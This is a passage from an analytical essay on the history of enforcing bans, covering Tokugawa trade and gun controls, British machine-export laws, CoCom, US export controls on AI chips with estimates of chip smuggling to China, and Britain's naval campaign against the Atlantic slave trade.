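The official caps are a poor guide to how far people obeyed. In four of the five years from 1704 to 1708, exports to China were roughly double the 6,000-kanme cap. Much of the excess was legal because, from 1697, the shogunate let merchants exchange extra imports for copper. Its main aim was to keep silver in the country, and silver exports fell sharply. Recorded silver exports to China averaged 6,184 kan (23 tonnes) a year in 1672–1684. In 1685–1697, exports of standard silver bars averaged 229 kan a year, less than a tonne.

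Those records leave out smuggled goods. Cullen argues that historians have exaggerated the amount. European smugglers of the time made their money by evading high import duties, which Japan did not have. They also had their own distribution networks, whereas smugglers in Japan had to sell through established merchants whom officials could question. The surviving evidence suggests that smuggling was an occasional venture rather than a steady business. Arano, however, blames rampant smuggling for a steep fall in Nagasaki's profits before the reforms of 1715.

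Court records are not a reliable measure of how much smuggling took place. Nagasaki's criminal registers list fewer than three smuggling cases a year on average between 1718 and 1862, but 53 during a crackdown that ran for about a year from early 1825. Smuggling itself probably did not rise and fall that sharply, so the jump suggests that officials missed or ignored many cases in ordinary years.

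The largest known breach of the restrictions was in Satsuma's imports of Chinese goods through Ryukyu. In the 1680s the shogunate limited these imports and tried to make the domain sell them at Nagasaki. Satsuma never kept to the limits, and Cullen considers them unenforceable because the shogunate could not risk antagonising so strong a lord. He roughly estimates that, at the peak, twenty ships a year each carried goods worth 200 kanme, a total of 4,000 kanme. About 1,000 kanme went to Nagasaki for legal sale. The other 3,000 would have equalled about 40 per cent of Nagasaki's recorded exports to China in 1804.

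Even so, Satsuma arrested stray Chinese ships and sent them to Nagasaki under escort, because it did not want competitors for its own trade. Several historians believe that Chinese smugglers used the islands off Satsuma freely. Cullen replies that this would imply either an implausibly large volume of goods or a Satsuma fleet sailing half empty. In 1839 the shogunate forbade Satsuma to trade in Chinese goods at all, but it had no officials in the domain to enforce the order and withdrew it in 1846.

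### From the repel order to Perry

The restrictions faced little outside pressure for most of their history. The English closed their trading post in 1623 because it made too little money, and the Dutch repeatedly considered leaving once they could no longer obtain silver. At home, economic growth reduced the incentive to go abroad, and Japanese producers learned to make the silk and sugar that Japan had once imported. All of this reduced the gain from evasion, so good enforcement alone does not explain why the rules lasted so long.

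From the 1790s Western ships came more often. Russian traders raided northern settlements after Japan turned them away, and in the 1820s some British and American whalers plundered the coast when officials refused to let them land. In 1825 the shogunate ordered coastal domains to fire on foreign ships and drive them off. Domains in northern Kyushu had used the same method against Chinese smugglers a century earlier, and in 1726 they killed several crewmen on two ships that refused to leave.

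Firing on a European warship was much riskier than firing on a merchant junk. After Britain attacked China in the Opium War of 1839–1842, Japanese leaders heard warnings that Japan might be next. In 1842 the shogunate softened the order and told officials to give foreign ships fuel, water and food before sending them away. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a war fleet and demanded a treaty, threatening to bombard Edo. The shogunate signed one in 1854 and a full commercial treaty in 1858.

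The restrictions survived smugglers and ambitious lords for more than two centuries, then gave way within a year to a foreign power willing to use force. Guards, informers and licences could control Japanese subjects and the merchants who wanted to keep trading at Nagasaki, but not a foreign government that cared little about its place in that trade. The rules against foreigners could therefore last only while no strong power challenged them, though the lack of a challenger explains less about why the Japanese themselves obeyed.

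### Did Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Japan also appears in discussions of arms control, largely because of *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to Japan in 1543, and Japanese gunsmiths soon copied and improved them. By the 1570s guns were deciding battles. Perrin argued that the Japanese then chose to return to the sword, stopped using guns after 1637 and lived almost without them for more than 200 years. Some readers saw a precedent for nuclear disarmament, and the magazine *Rain* titled its review "Giving Up the Bomb".

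Historians of Japan have rejected Perrin's central claim. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, draws on Japanese research to show that guns remained common in the countryside. Peasants in the main districts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after the date when Perrin says guns disappeared. In one group of mountain villages, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. Some estimates put the national total at 150,000 to 200,000, according to the wiki Samurai Archives.

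Villagers used these guns mostly to hunt and protect crops. The historian David Howell, whose work Lauro builds on, describes the peasant's gun as a farm tool. The warrior elite also kept guns, and carried them in processions and at weddings and funerals as signs of power.

The authorities restricted who could have a gun and what they could do with it. Domains kept registers, and villages handled daily control. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted more. A 1610 ordinance made the destruction of the whole village the penalty for using weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also kept to an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during protests. Enforcement was imperfect, and early nineteenth-century surveys found many unregistered guns. But armed violence between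 villagers was rare, which Enomoto attributes to the wider political order rather than a shortage of weapons.

Writers still repeat the older story despite the criticism. Enomoto traces it through academic work and journalism on both sides of the American gun debate. Maas's essay on AI for Verfassungsblog also counts a Japanese firearms ban among past cases of restraint. Japan is a poor example of a society renouncing a weapon, because its people kept their guns and used them routinely.

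The claim that Japan slowed the development of guns is better supported. Perrin reported that in 1607 the shogunate told gunmakers to move to a single town and clear every order with the government, which then approved almost no orders except its own. Lauro agrees that gun production and military technology declined, and attributes this to the lack of war, the limits on weapons and reduced contact with foreigners. Scholars disagree about which mattered most. According to the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the historian Peter Lorge thinks peace made better guns unnecessary, while Alexander Astroth argues that the shogunate deliberately stopped innovation so that the lords could not arm themselves.

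The two explanations are hard to separate, because the same government kept the peace and controlled the gunsmiths. Either way, Japan could safely leave its weapons unimproved only while no better-armed rival threatened it. By the mid-nineteenth century the shogunate, which had spent two centuries trying to limit the lords' access to guns, was urging them to make their own.

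## Bans on exporting machines and know-how

A state that leads in a technology may try to delay foreign rivals by stopping machines, drawings and skilled people from leaving the country. The Ming and Tokugawa rulers, by contrast, mainly wanted control at home. Export bans fail when workers carry the knowledge abroad, exporters win exemptions, or rivals build their own version.

Knowledge carried by people is especially hard to stop because one traveller may be enough. In an invented example, 1,000 workers know a machine well enough to rebuild it, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of moving to a rival country and succeeding there. The rival then gains one such worker a year on average. If officials stop nine out of ten, it has to wait about ten years. With n workers, a yearly chance q that each one leaves, and a share s that officials stop, the average wait in years is

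1 / (n × q × (1 − s)).

If the industry grows to 10,000 workers, the average wait falls to one year, even though the officials still stop nine out of ten who try to leave. A ban on emigration therefore gets weaker as the industry it protects expands.

### Britain's laws on artisans and machines

In the eighteenth century foreign governments tried hard to recruit the people who ran Britain's textile and metal industries. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester, spent decades obtaining tools, samples and workmen for France, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*.

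In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, with a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A worker who stayed abroad for six months after an official warning lost his property in Britain and his right to inherit. A later act raised the fine to £500 for each worker recruited. In 1774 Parliament banned exports of tools for making cotton, linen, wool and silk, and by 1786 it had added equipment for papermaking, glass, pottery and leather. France kept acquiring British workers and machines despite these laws, as *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes.

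Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traced the enforcement of these laws through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of it. He concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite officials' ingenuity. Some artisans lied under oath to get through the ports. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, told American customs officers, who laughed and wrote it down, that an oath belonged to whoever imposed it.

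Smugglers also got machines out of Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog essay based on Jeremy's article, describes them loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance against discovery. The insurance turned the risk of seizure into an ordinary business cost. Britain also had few ways to identify offenders once they were abroad. One was its consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

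### How Samuel Slater took cotton spinning to America

Samuel Slater grew up in Derbyshire and spent more than six years as an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt. Strutt was a partner of Richard Arkwright, who had opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed for New York, reportedly dressed as a farm worker and carrying no drawings or models.

In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had bought copies of Arkwright's machines, but nobody there could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and the mill at Pawtucket began spinning in December 1790. Brown's problem was common. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that foreigners who bought British machines or learned their designs often still needed experienced engineers. Men who had worked with Slater later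 built their own mills, and by the end of 1809 the US Treasury had reports of 87 American cotton mills.

The Pawtucket mill opened 19 years after Cromford. A mill in the Rhineland, also named Cromford, was using Arkwright's methods by about 1784, 13 years after the original opened. These gaps are upper limits on how long the British laws delayed the technology, because it would have taken some time to spread anyway. The Americans had been at war until 1783 and had little capital for factories. Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, attributes the timing of the transfer to market forces and technical constraints as well as to efforts to help or obstruct it.

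### Licences and repeal

Many British textile firms supported the bans because they wanted to keep machines from their foreign competitors, but machine makers wanted to sell abroad. In 1824 Parliament let artisans emigrate freely but kept the ban on exporting the main textile machines. The Board of Trade then began to license exports of other machinery case by case.

A mechanic could legally move to France and build a spinning machine there, but could not legally ship one from Manchester. The Board also licensed exports of machine tools, which foreign workshops could use to make the banned machines. The Board's licence books and the customs service's lists of seizures survive, but neither shows how much was smuggled, because the licence books record legal exports and the lists include only what officers caught.

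Foreign workshops were by then serious competitors. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, had begun building textile machines in what is now Belgium around 1799, and his family's firm became a major manufacturer. The ban was costing British machine makers sales while no longer keeping much from foreigners, and Parliament repealed it in 1843.

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its lists included dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The members needed common rules because a buyer refused by one country could otherwise have turned to another.

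CoCom made decisions by consensus and had no enforcement staff of its own, as the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported. Each member applied the rules through its own laws. A government could ask the others to approve an exception for a particular sale, and any member could block it. Exceptions gave exporters a legal way to sell restricted goods, but a company whose government would never win approval had a reason to disguise what it was selling.

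In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* gives the price as $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. The exporters told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model, which CoCom's rules allowed, and were meant for the electric power industry. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computer controls. According to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, the two companies delivered eight machines in all between 1982 and 1984.

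A former employee of the trading firm that handled the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and acted only in 1987, under American pressure. A Japanese court then fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines, and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences.

The political consequences were more severe. The chairman and the president of Toshiba, the parent company, resigned. The Reagan administration preferred to help Japan and Norway improve their controls, but most of Congress wanted harsh punishment, and in 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years. CoCom's members also promised stricter enforcement. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* treats the case as evidence of weaknesses in CoCom itself.

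American officials argued that the machines helped Soviet submarines avoid detection. How much they helped is uncertain, because the Soviet navy was already building quieter submarines before the machines arrived and had learned from spies how easily the Americans could track its older ones.

Judging how much the whole embargo slowed Soviet technology is even harder. Estimates usually start from the gap between the two sides. For example, IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc introduced its own machines based on that design about eight years later, in the early 1970s. But the Soviet Union chose to copy an existing design, which guaranteed that it would be behind. Its factories also had trouble making reliable components, and its planners gave managers little reason to innovate. The embargo may have made these problems worse, but it cannot have caused the whole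 eight-year gap.

CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members kept their control lists until they set up a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run advanced AI. The first rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia, the leading maker, could no longer sell its A100 and H100 in China. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), it launched two modified chips, the A800 and H800, to comply with the rule. They exchanged data more slowly but kept most of the originals' processing power.

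A second rule closed this gap in November 2023. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that roughly a million Nvidia chips entered China legally in 2024. Most were models that Nvidia had weakened to meet the limits.

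American policy then changed direction several times:

- January 2025. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that it was the first to put the weights of advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) under export control. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.
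- April 2025. The government stopped exports of the H20, then reversed its decision three months later, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes. China later restricted imports of the chip itself.
- December 2025. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
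- January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, put the H200 decision into effect. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for such chips with case-by-case review.

Until late 2026 Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, usually legally. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies using foreign data centres to get around the limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

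The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

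As of early December 2026, BIS can still approve sales of the H200 to China, but Nvidia no longer ships it there. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter and forecasts no more such sales.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

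Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. They give central figures of 530,000 and 700,000. (The combined figure is not halfway between them, because Epoch averaged thousands of simulated outcomes, some of them very large.)

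Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central guess is that journalists and officials have found a quarter of all smuggled chips, but it allows for 10 to 80 per cent. If they had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. The central guess draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

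Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. In one, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that an Nvidia audit failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Removing Megaspeed would cut the computing power on Epoch's list by about 40 per cent, although the estimate already allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

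Other evidence also suggests that smuggling may be large-scale. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call the data patchy and likely unreliable (CNAS 2025).

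More recent claims give higher figures. Grunewald cites a report that one businesswoman with ties to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, but that claim comes from two unnamed people. He thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

Prosecutors have brought several cases, usually long after the chips had been shipped. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals in California with sending chips through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of another Californian business over servers worth more than $300 million. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records, because American rules control the sale of a chip but include no check on where it ends up. By the time investigators have traced a chip,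 a buyer may have used it for most of its working life.

Nvidia also had a commercial interest in looser rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling while lobbying for more sales to China, as Grunewald recounts. In late November 2026, shortly before Huang testified to Congress, the company announced that firms renting out its chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

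### Delay and Chinese substitutes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Their share had fallen over time. The controls probably contributed, but American companies' enormous spending on data centres would have reduced China's share anyway.

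China's own chips have filled only part of the gap. David Feith, who argues for strict controls, writes for the Hudson Institute that Huawei's latest chip in 2026 was worse than Nvidia's H100 of 2022. He cites an estimate that Huawei would produce computing power equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States.

Critics of the controls point to Chinese makers' growing sales at home. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that these makers had 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. The controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to choose local suppliers. But a larger share of a restricted market does not mean that China has more computing power than it would have had with free access to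 Nvidia's chips. The Chinese government was also already paying for a domestic chip industry before 2022.

The United States has also tried to stop people from carrying knowledge to China. Its 2022 rules barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Like the British artisan laws, they reach only people the state can punish. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had already hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at Taiwan's TSMC, in 2017.

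### How much time the controls bought

Britain's laws may have delayed cotton spinning abroad by a few years, but they could not explain all of the 13 years it took to reach the Rhineland or the 19 it took to reach Rhode Island. Once one capable worker had arrived, the laws did little to stop the technology from spreading further. CoCom probably had more effect, because the Soviet Union needed a continuing supply of complex equipment that it struggled to copy. Still, there is no good way to tell how much of the eight-year gap in computers was due to the embargo and how much to the failings of Soviet industry.

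If the amount of computing power in China doubles every year, export controls on AI chips that halve it delay the country by roughly one year. The delay so far would be about one year if Chinese companies would have bought twice as much computing power without the controls, and about two years if they would have bought four times as much. Both are plausible, but nobody knows how much they would have bought.

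Smuggling has reduced the delay. If smuggled chips were a third of China's total, they raised it to 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. If the total doubled every year, China would have needed about seven more months (log₂(1.5) = 0.58 years) to reach the same level without smuggling. Epoch's low and high estimates give roughly three and fourteen months. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

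Smuggled chips also do less lasting damage to an export control than an emigrant like Slater did. Slater could rebuild a spinning machine with a few craftsmen and teach others to do the same, but a Chinese company cannot make more H100s by owning one. It needs a new shipment each time it expands, so even imperfect enforcement can keep slowing it down. This will hold only until Chinese factories can make competitive chips in large numbers.

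## How Britain enforced a ban on the Atlantic slave trade

Britain outlawed slave trading by its subjects in 1807, but foreigners could still take over the trade, so Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make other countries stop too. This campaign is the best-documented long effort by one state to enforce a ban on others. The Royal Navy never stopped the trade at sea, and it ended only when Brazil and Cuba, the last large buyers, enforced their own bans.

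The slave trade dealt in human beings rather than a technology, which limits the comparison with machines or chips. Each loaded ship the navy caught could free several hundred people, even if the trade continued. But policing a profitable trade across borders posed much the same practical problems, including local officials who ignored the trafficking.

### The 1807 Act and wartime searches

British ships carried 52 per cent of the people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805 (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*). An Act of Parliament banned British subjects from taking part in the trade from 1 May 1807. Slaving under the British flag fell quickly (Martinez, 2008, *Antislavery Courts*), but traders could use another country's flag. Spain and Portugal still allowed the trade. The United States banned it from 1808 and soon stopped most imports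 into its own territory, but did little to police American ships elsewhere.

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could search neutral ships for enemy goods, as any country at war could, and the navy used this right to catch slavers as well. In 1808 it seized the *Amedie*, an American ship taking 105 captives to Cuba. The British courts freed the captives, ruling that an owner who wanted a slave ship back had to prove that his own country's law permitted the trade. At the peak, in 1814, British courts tried about a fifth of the known slaving voyages that set out that year.

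The right to search ended with the war. In 1817 a British court overturned the seizure of a French slaver, *Le Louis*. France had banned the trade by then, but the court held that Britain could not search a French ship in peacetime unless the ship was a pirate or a treaty allowed it.

### Paying for the right to search

Britain therefore needed other governments' consent, and was willing to pay for it. In 1815 it promised Portugal £300,000 and forgave the rest of a £600,000 loan. In return, Portugal banned the trade north of the equator, which left most of its traffic to Brazil legal. In 1817 Spain accepted £400,000 and agreed to stop trading north of the equator at once and everywhere from 1820. Until then, a lawful Spanish slave ship had to carry a royal passport, according to the treaty text in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. France turned down both money and a Caribbean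 island.

These sums were far less than Spain and Portugal would have lost by giving up the trade, so both had reason to take the money and enforce the ban weakly. But the 1817 agreements also allowed warships of either country to stop and search the other's merchant ships, which Britain could do without Spanish or Portuguese help. The Netherlands signed a similar treaty, and Brazil joined in 1826 in exchange for British recognition of its independence.

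The navy's West Africa Squadron did most of the searching from 1819. It had fewer than ten ships on station before 1835 and about thirty by the mid-1840s. Crews received a share of the value of the ships they captured.

### Courts with judges from two countries

Foreign governments did not trust British courts to judge their ships, so the treaties set up "courts of mixed commission". Each court had one judge from Britain and one from the partner country, and its rulings could not be appealed. If the judges disagreed, the court drew lots between two arbitrators, one from each country, and the one chosen cast the deciding vote.

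In the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone, British judges decided 81 of the 109 cases alone because the Brazilian seat was empty. Many European officials died of tropical diseases, and Britain replaced its own much faster than other governments did. The British and Brazilian judges disagreed in ten cases, and each time the arbitrator sided with his compatriot, so Britain had a roughly even chance of winning a disputed case. Overall, the mixed courts at Freetown condemned 484 ships and released 29.

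The courts could not punish crews. They auctioned condemned ships, and slave traders sometimes bought them, so in later years the authorities broke up some of the ships.

### Flags, the equator and empty ships

Slave traders adapted to each new rule. A ship might carry both French and Portuguese papers and fly whichever flag protected it from being searched by the approaching warship. The courts responded by also considering where the owner lived and what route the ship had taken. Other captains got rid of their captives before a warship could reach the ship. Amendments in 1822 and 1823 allowed the courts to condemn a ship if slaves had been aboard earlier in the voyage.

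The Portuguese exemption south of the equator was harder to deal with. The navy captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than 400 people on board and took it to Rio de Janeiro, where the mixed court refused the case because the ship was Portuguese rather than Brazilian. A British crew then sailed it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. The judges there reluctantly released it in 1834 because the navy had captured it south of the equator, and it set off for the Americas again with its captives.

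The most damaging gap was that the navy could not seize an empty slaver. Traders held captives in barracks on shore until a ship was ready to leave. In an invented example, a slaver waits sixty days on the coast, loads overnight and needs three more days to get clear, and a patrol has a 1 per cent chance of meeting it on any given day. If the patrol can seize only loaded ships, the chance of capture is about 3 per cent. If it can seize empty ones too, the chance over all sixty-three days is

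1 − 0.99⁶³ ≈ 47 per cent.

"Equipment clauses" gave the navy this power by listing fittings that justified detaining a ship. The list in the 1842 treaty with Portugal, printed in The Gazette, included open gratings in place of ordinary closed hatches and more partitions than lawful trade required. Judges also looked for chains, planks for a slave deck, and far more food and water than the crew could need. One suspicious item was enough to justify detention. Captors had previously risked owing the owner compensation if the court released a ship. Under the treaty's next article, an owner whose ship carried any of these items got no compensation, even if the court did not condemn the ship.

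The Dutch accepted such a clause early, and after a Spanish royal order of 1826 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, proposed that Spain do the same, according to *The treaty of 1835* (2009). Spain did not agree until 1835. By April 1838 the navy had taken 29 ships under the Spanish clause, 19 of them empty, Captain Pechell told Parliament, according to Hansard. He offered this as proof against critics' claims that officers were letting slavers load before seizing them.

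Slavers then switched from the Spanish flag to the Portuguese. Portugal refused an equipment clause, so in 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slavers without Portugal's consent. Portugal signed the new treaty in 1842. Brazil's legislature also refused the clause, but in 1839 British judges on the mixed courts began using the old treaty to condemn Brazilian ships that carried no slaves. Martinez thinks the Brazilian judges who objected probably had the better legal argument.

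Many slavers responded by flying no flag. The navy could board these ships, but their crews were less likely to face trial at home. Other slavers sailed to Africa under the American flag, which kept British patrols away until 1862, and changed flags after taking captives aboard.

### How many people the navy freed

Ship seizures are a poor guide to how much of the trade Britain stopped. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) uses the database of slave voyages that Eltis helped to build. It counts about 9,000 voyages after 1807 that carried captives from Africa or tried to. Warships and officials of all countries detained just under a quarter of the ships but freed only 181,000 people, about 6 per cent of those taken from Africa. The shares differ so much because only one in three detained ships had captives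 on board.

Another 2.8 million people landed in the Americas as slaves in those six decades. SlaveVoyages, which manages the database, estimates that 10.7 million landed over the whole history of the trade, so more than a quarter arrived after Britain's ban.

These figures understate how effective enforcement was, because much of the trade they count was still legal. Traders could legally supply Cuba until 1820 and Brazil until 1830. Counting only illegal voyages would roughly double the share of people freed, to about 12 per cent. Even so, Domingues da Silva and colleagues conclude that the patrols never came close to achieving their aim.

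The number freed also leaves out people whom traders never shipped because their ships were seized. The mixed courts condemned at least 225 empty ships, which could have carried 90,000 people at about 400 captives each. The true number saved is probably lower, since traders could put some of the same captives on other ships. Palmerston, foreign secretary for much of the period, put the figure at 190,000 over ten years, including ships tried in purely British courts, but he was defending the policy to a parliamentary committee.

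Slave prices in the Americas rose during the campaign, which, as with Chinese silk, increased the reward for traders whose ships got through. Some naval officers thought that traders packed captives more tightly as a result, though Palmerston denied it.

Many captives died on the voyage to the court, and those who were freed often gained little freedom. In Cuba and Brazil, officials hired them out as "apprentices", and many lived much as slaves did. Conditions were better around Freetown, where some farmed for themselves and others made their way home. Britain sent tens of thousands more to its Caribbean colonies, often without asking them.

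### What the campaign cost and who kept it going

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly to disease, and 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Their economic estimate has eight parts:

| Source of loss | Average yearly cost, % of national income |
|---|---|
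| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trading and supplies for it | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

The eight figures add up to 1.95, not 1.78. A bigger problem is that the total combines three policies: leaving the slave trade, freeing the slaves in Britain's own colonies, and making other countries stop. The largest items are estimates of the business Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves. Only the first row is the direct cost of enforcement, about a thirty-sixth of the stated total. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

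Britain still had no obvious selfish reason to pay even that much. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition served the interests of industrial capitalists, but later research found that the slave trade and the sugar colonies were still highly profitable in 1807. After losing their own supply of slaves, Britain's Caribbean planters did want the government to cut off their foreign rivals' supply, but Kaufmann and Pape argue that the planters had little political influence left by the late 1830s, when the campaign intensified.

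They credit Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Many believed that God would punish Britain for slavery, and saw it as part of the same corruption that excluded them from power at home. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of voters. The two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither could safely ignore them. In 1841 a government fell after it proposed lower duties on foreign sugar, most of it grown by slaves. The Foreign Office also had its own slave trade department, which kept the work going between elections.

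Support for the naval patrols nearly collapsed in the late 1840s. Parliament equalised the sugar duties in 1846, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply. By the end of the decade traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s, although the squadron was larger than ever. William Smith, a former judge at Freetown, told Parliament that the campaign had failed and that demand would always create a supply. In March 1850 the House of Commons voted 232 to 154 against withdrawing the squadron and leaving the treaties. Gwee and Tan's study of such votes, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols.

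### Why the trade to Brazil and Cuba ended

The trade was most vulnerable where captives came ashore, because a ship that evaded patrols in the open Atlantic still had to land hundreds of people and sell them. For decades officials in Brazil and Cuba allowed these landings and sales. In 1836, sixteen years after Spain's ban took full effect, a Havana newspaper advertised newly arrived Africans for sale.

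In 1845 Brazil announced that it would withdraw from its treaty with Britain, and Parliament responded by authorising the navy to search Brazilian ships anyway. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships and traders' depots. The Brazilian government then began to enforce its own ban, and the trade collapsed.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute this decision to British coercion and credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the slave trade overall. Martinez gives more credit to Brazil's own enforcement and to changing attitudes there. The timing suggests that the raids mattered a great deal, because Brazil had ignored much weaker pressure for more than twenty years. But the British navy could not police every beach and slave market in Brazil, so it needed the Brazilian government to act.

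The Cuban trade fell in the late 1840s and then recovered, mostly in ships flying the American flag or no flag. When the British navy began searching suspected slavers in Cuban waters in 1858, the American reaction was so hostile that Britain backed down, fearing the United States might seize Cuba. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870*, Abraham Lincoln's government wanted to keep Britain from siding with the South in the American Civil War, so in 1862 it agreed to mutual searches near Africa and Cuba and to new mixed courts. Those courts never heard a case. Slavers had lost the last flag that protected them from searches, and Cuban officials, who could see that the trade was ending, enforced the law more actively. Cuba banned further imports in 1867.

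American consent was therefore probably decisive for Cuba, but the Brazilian trade had ended twelve years earlier without it.

### The limits of British power

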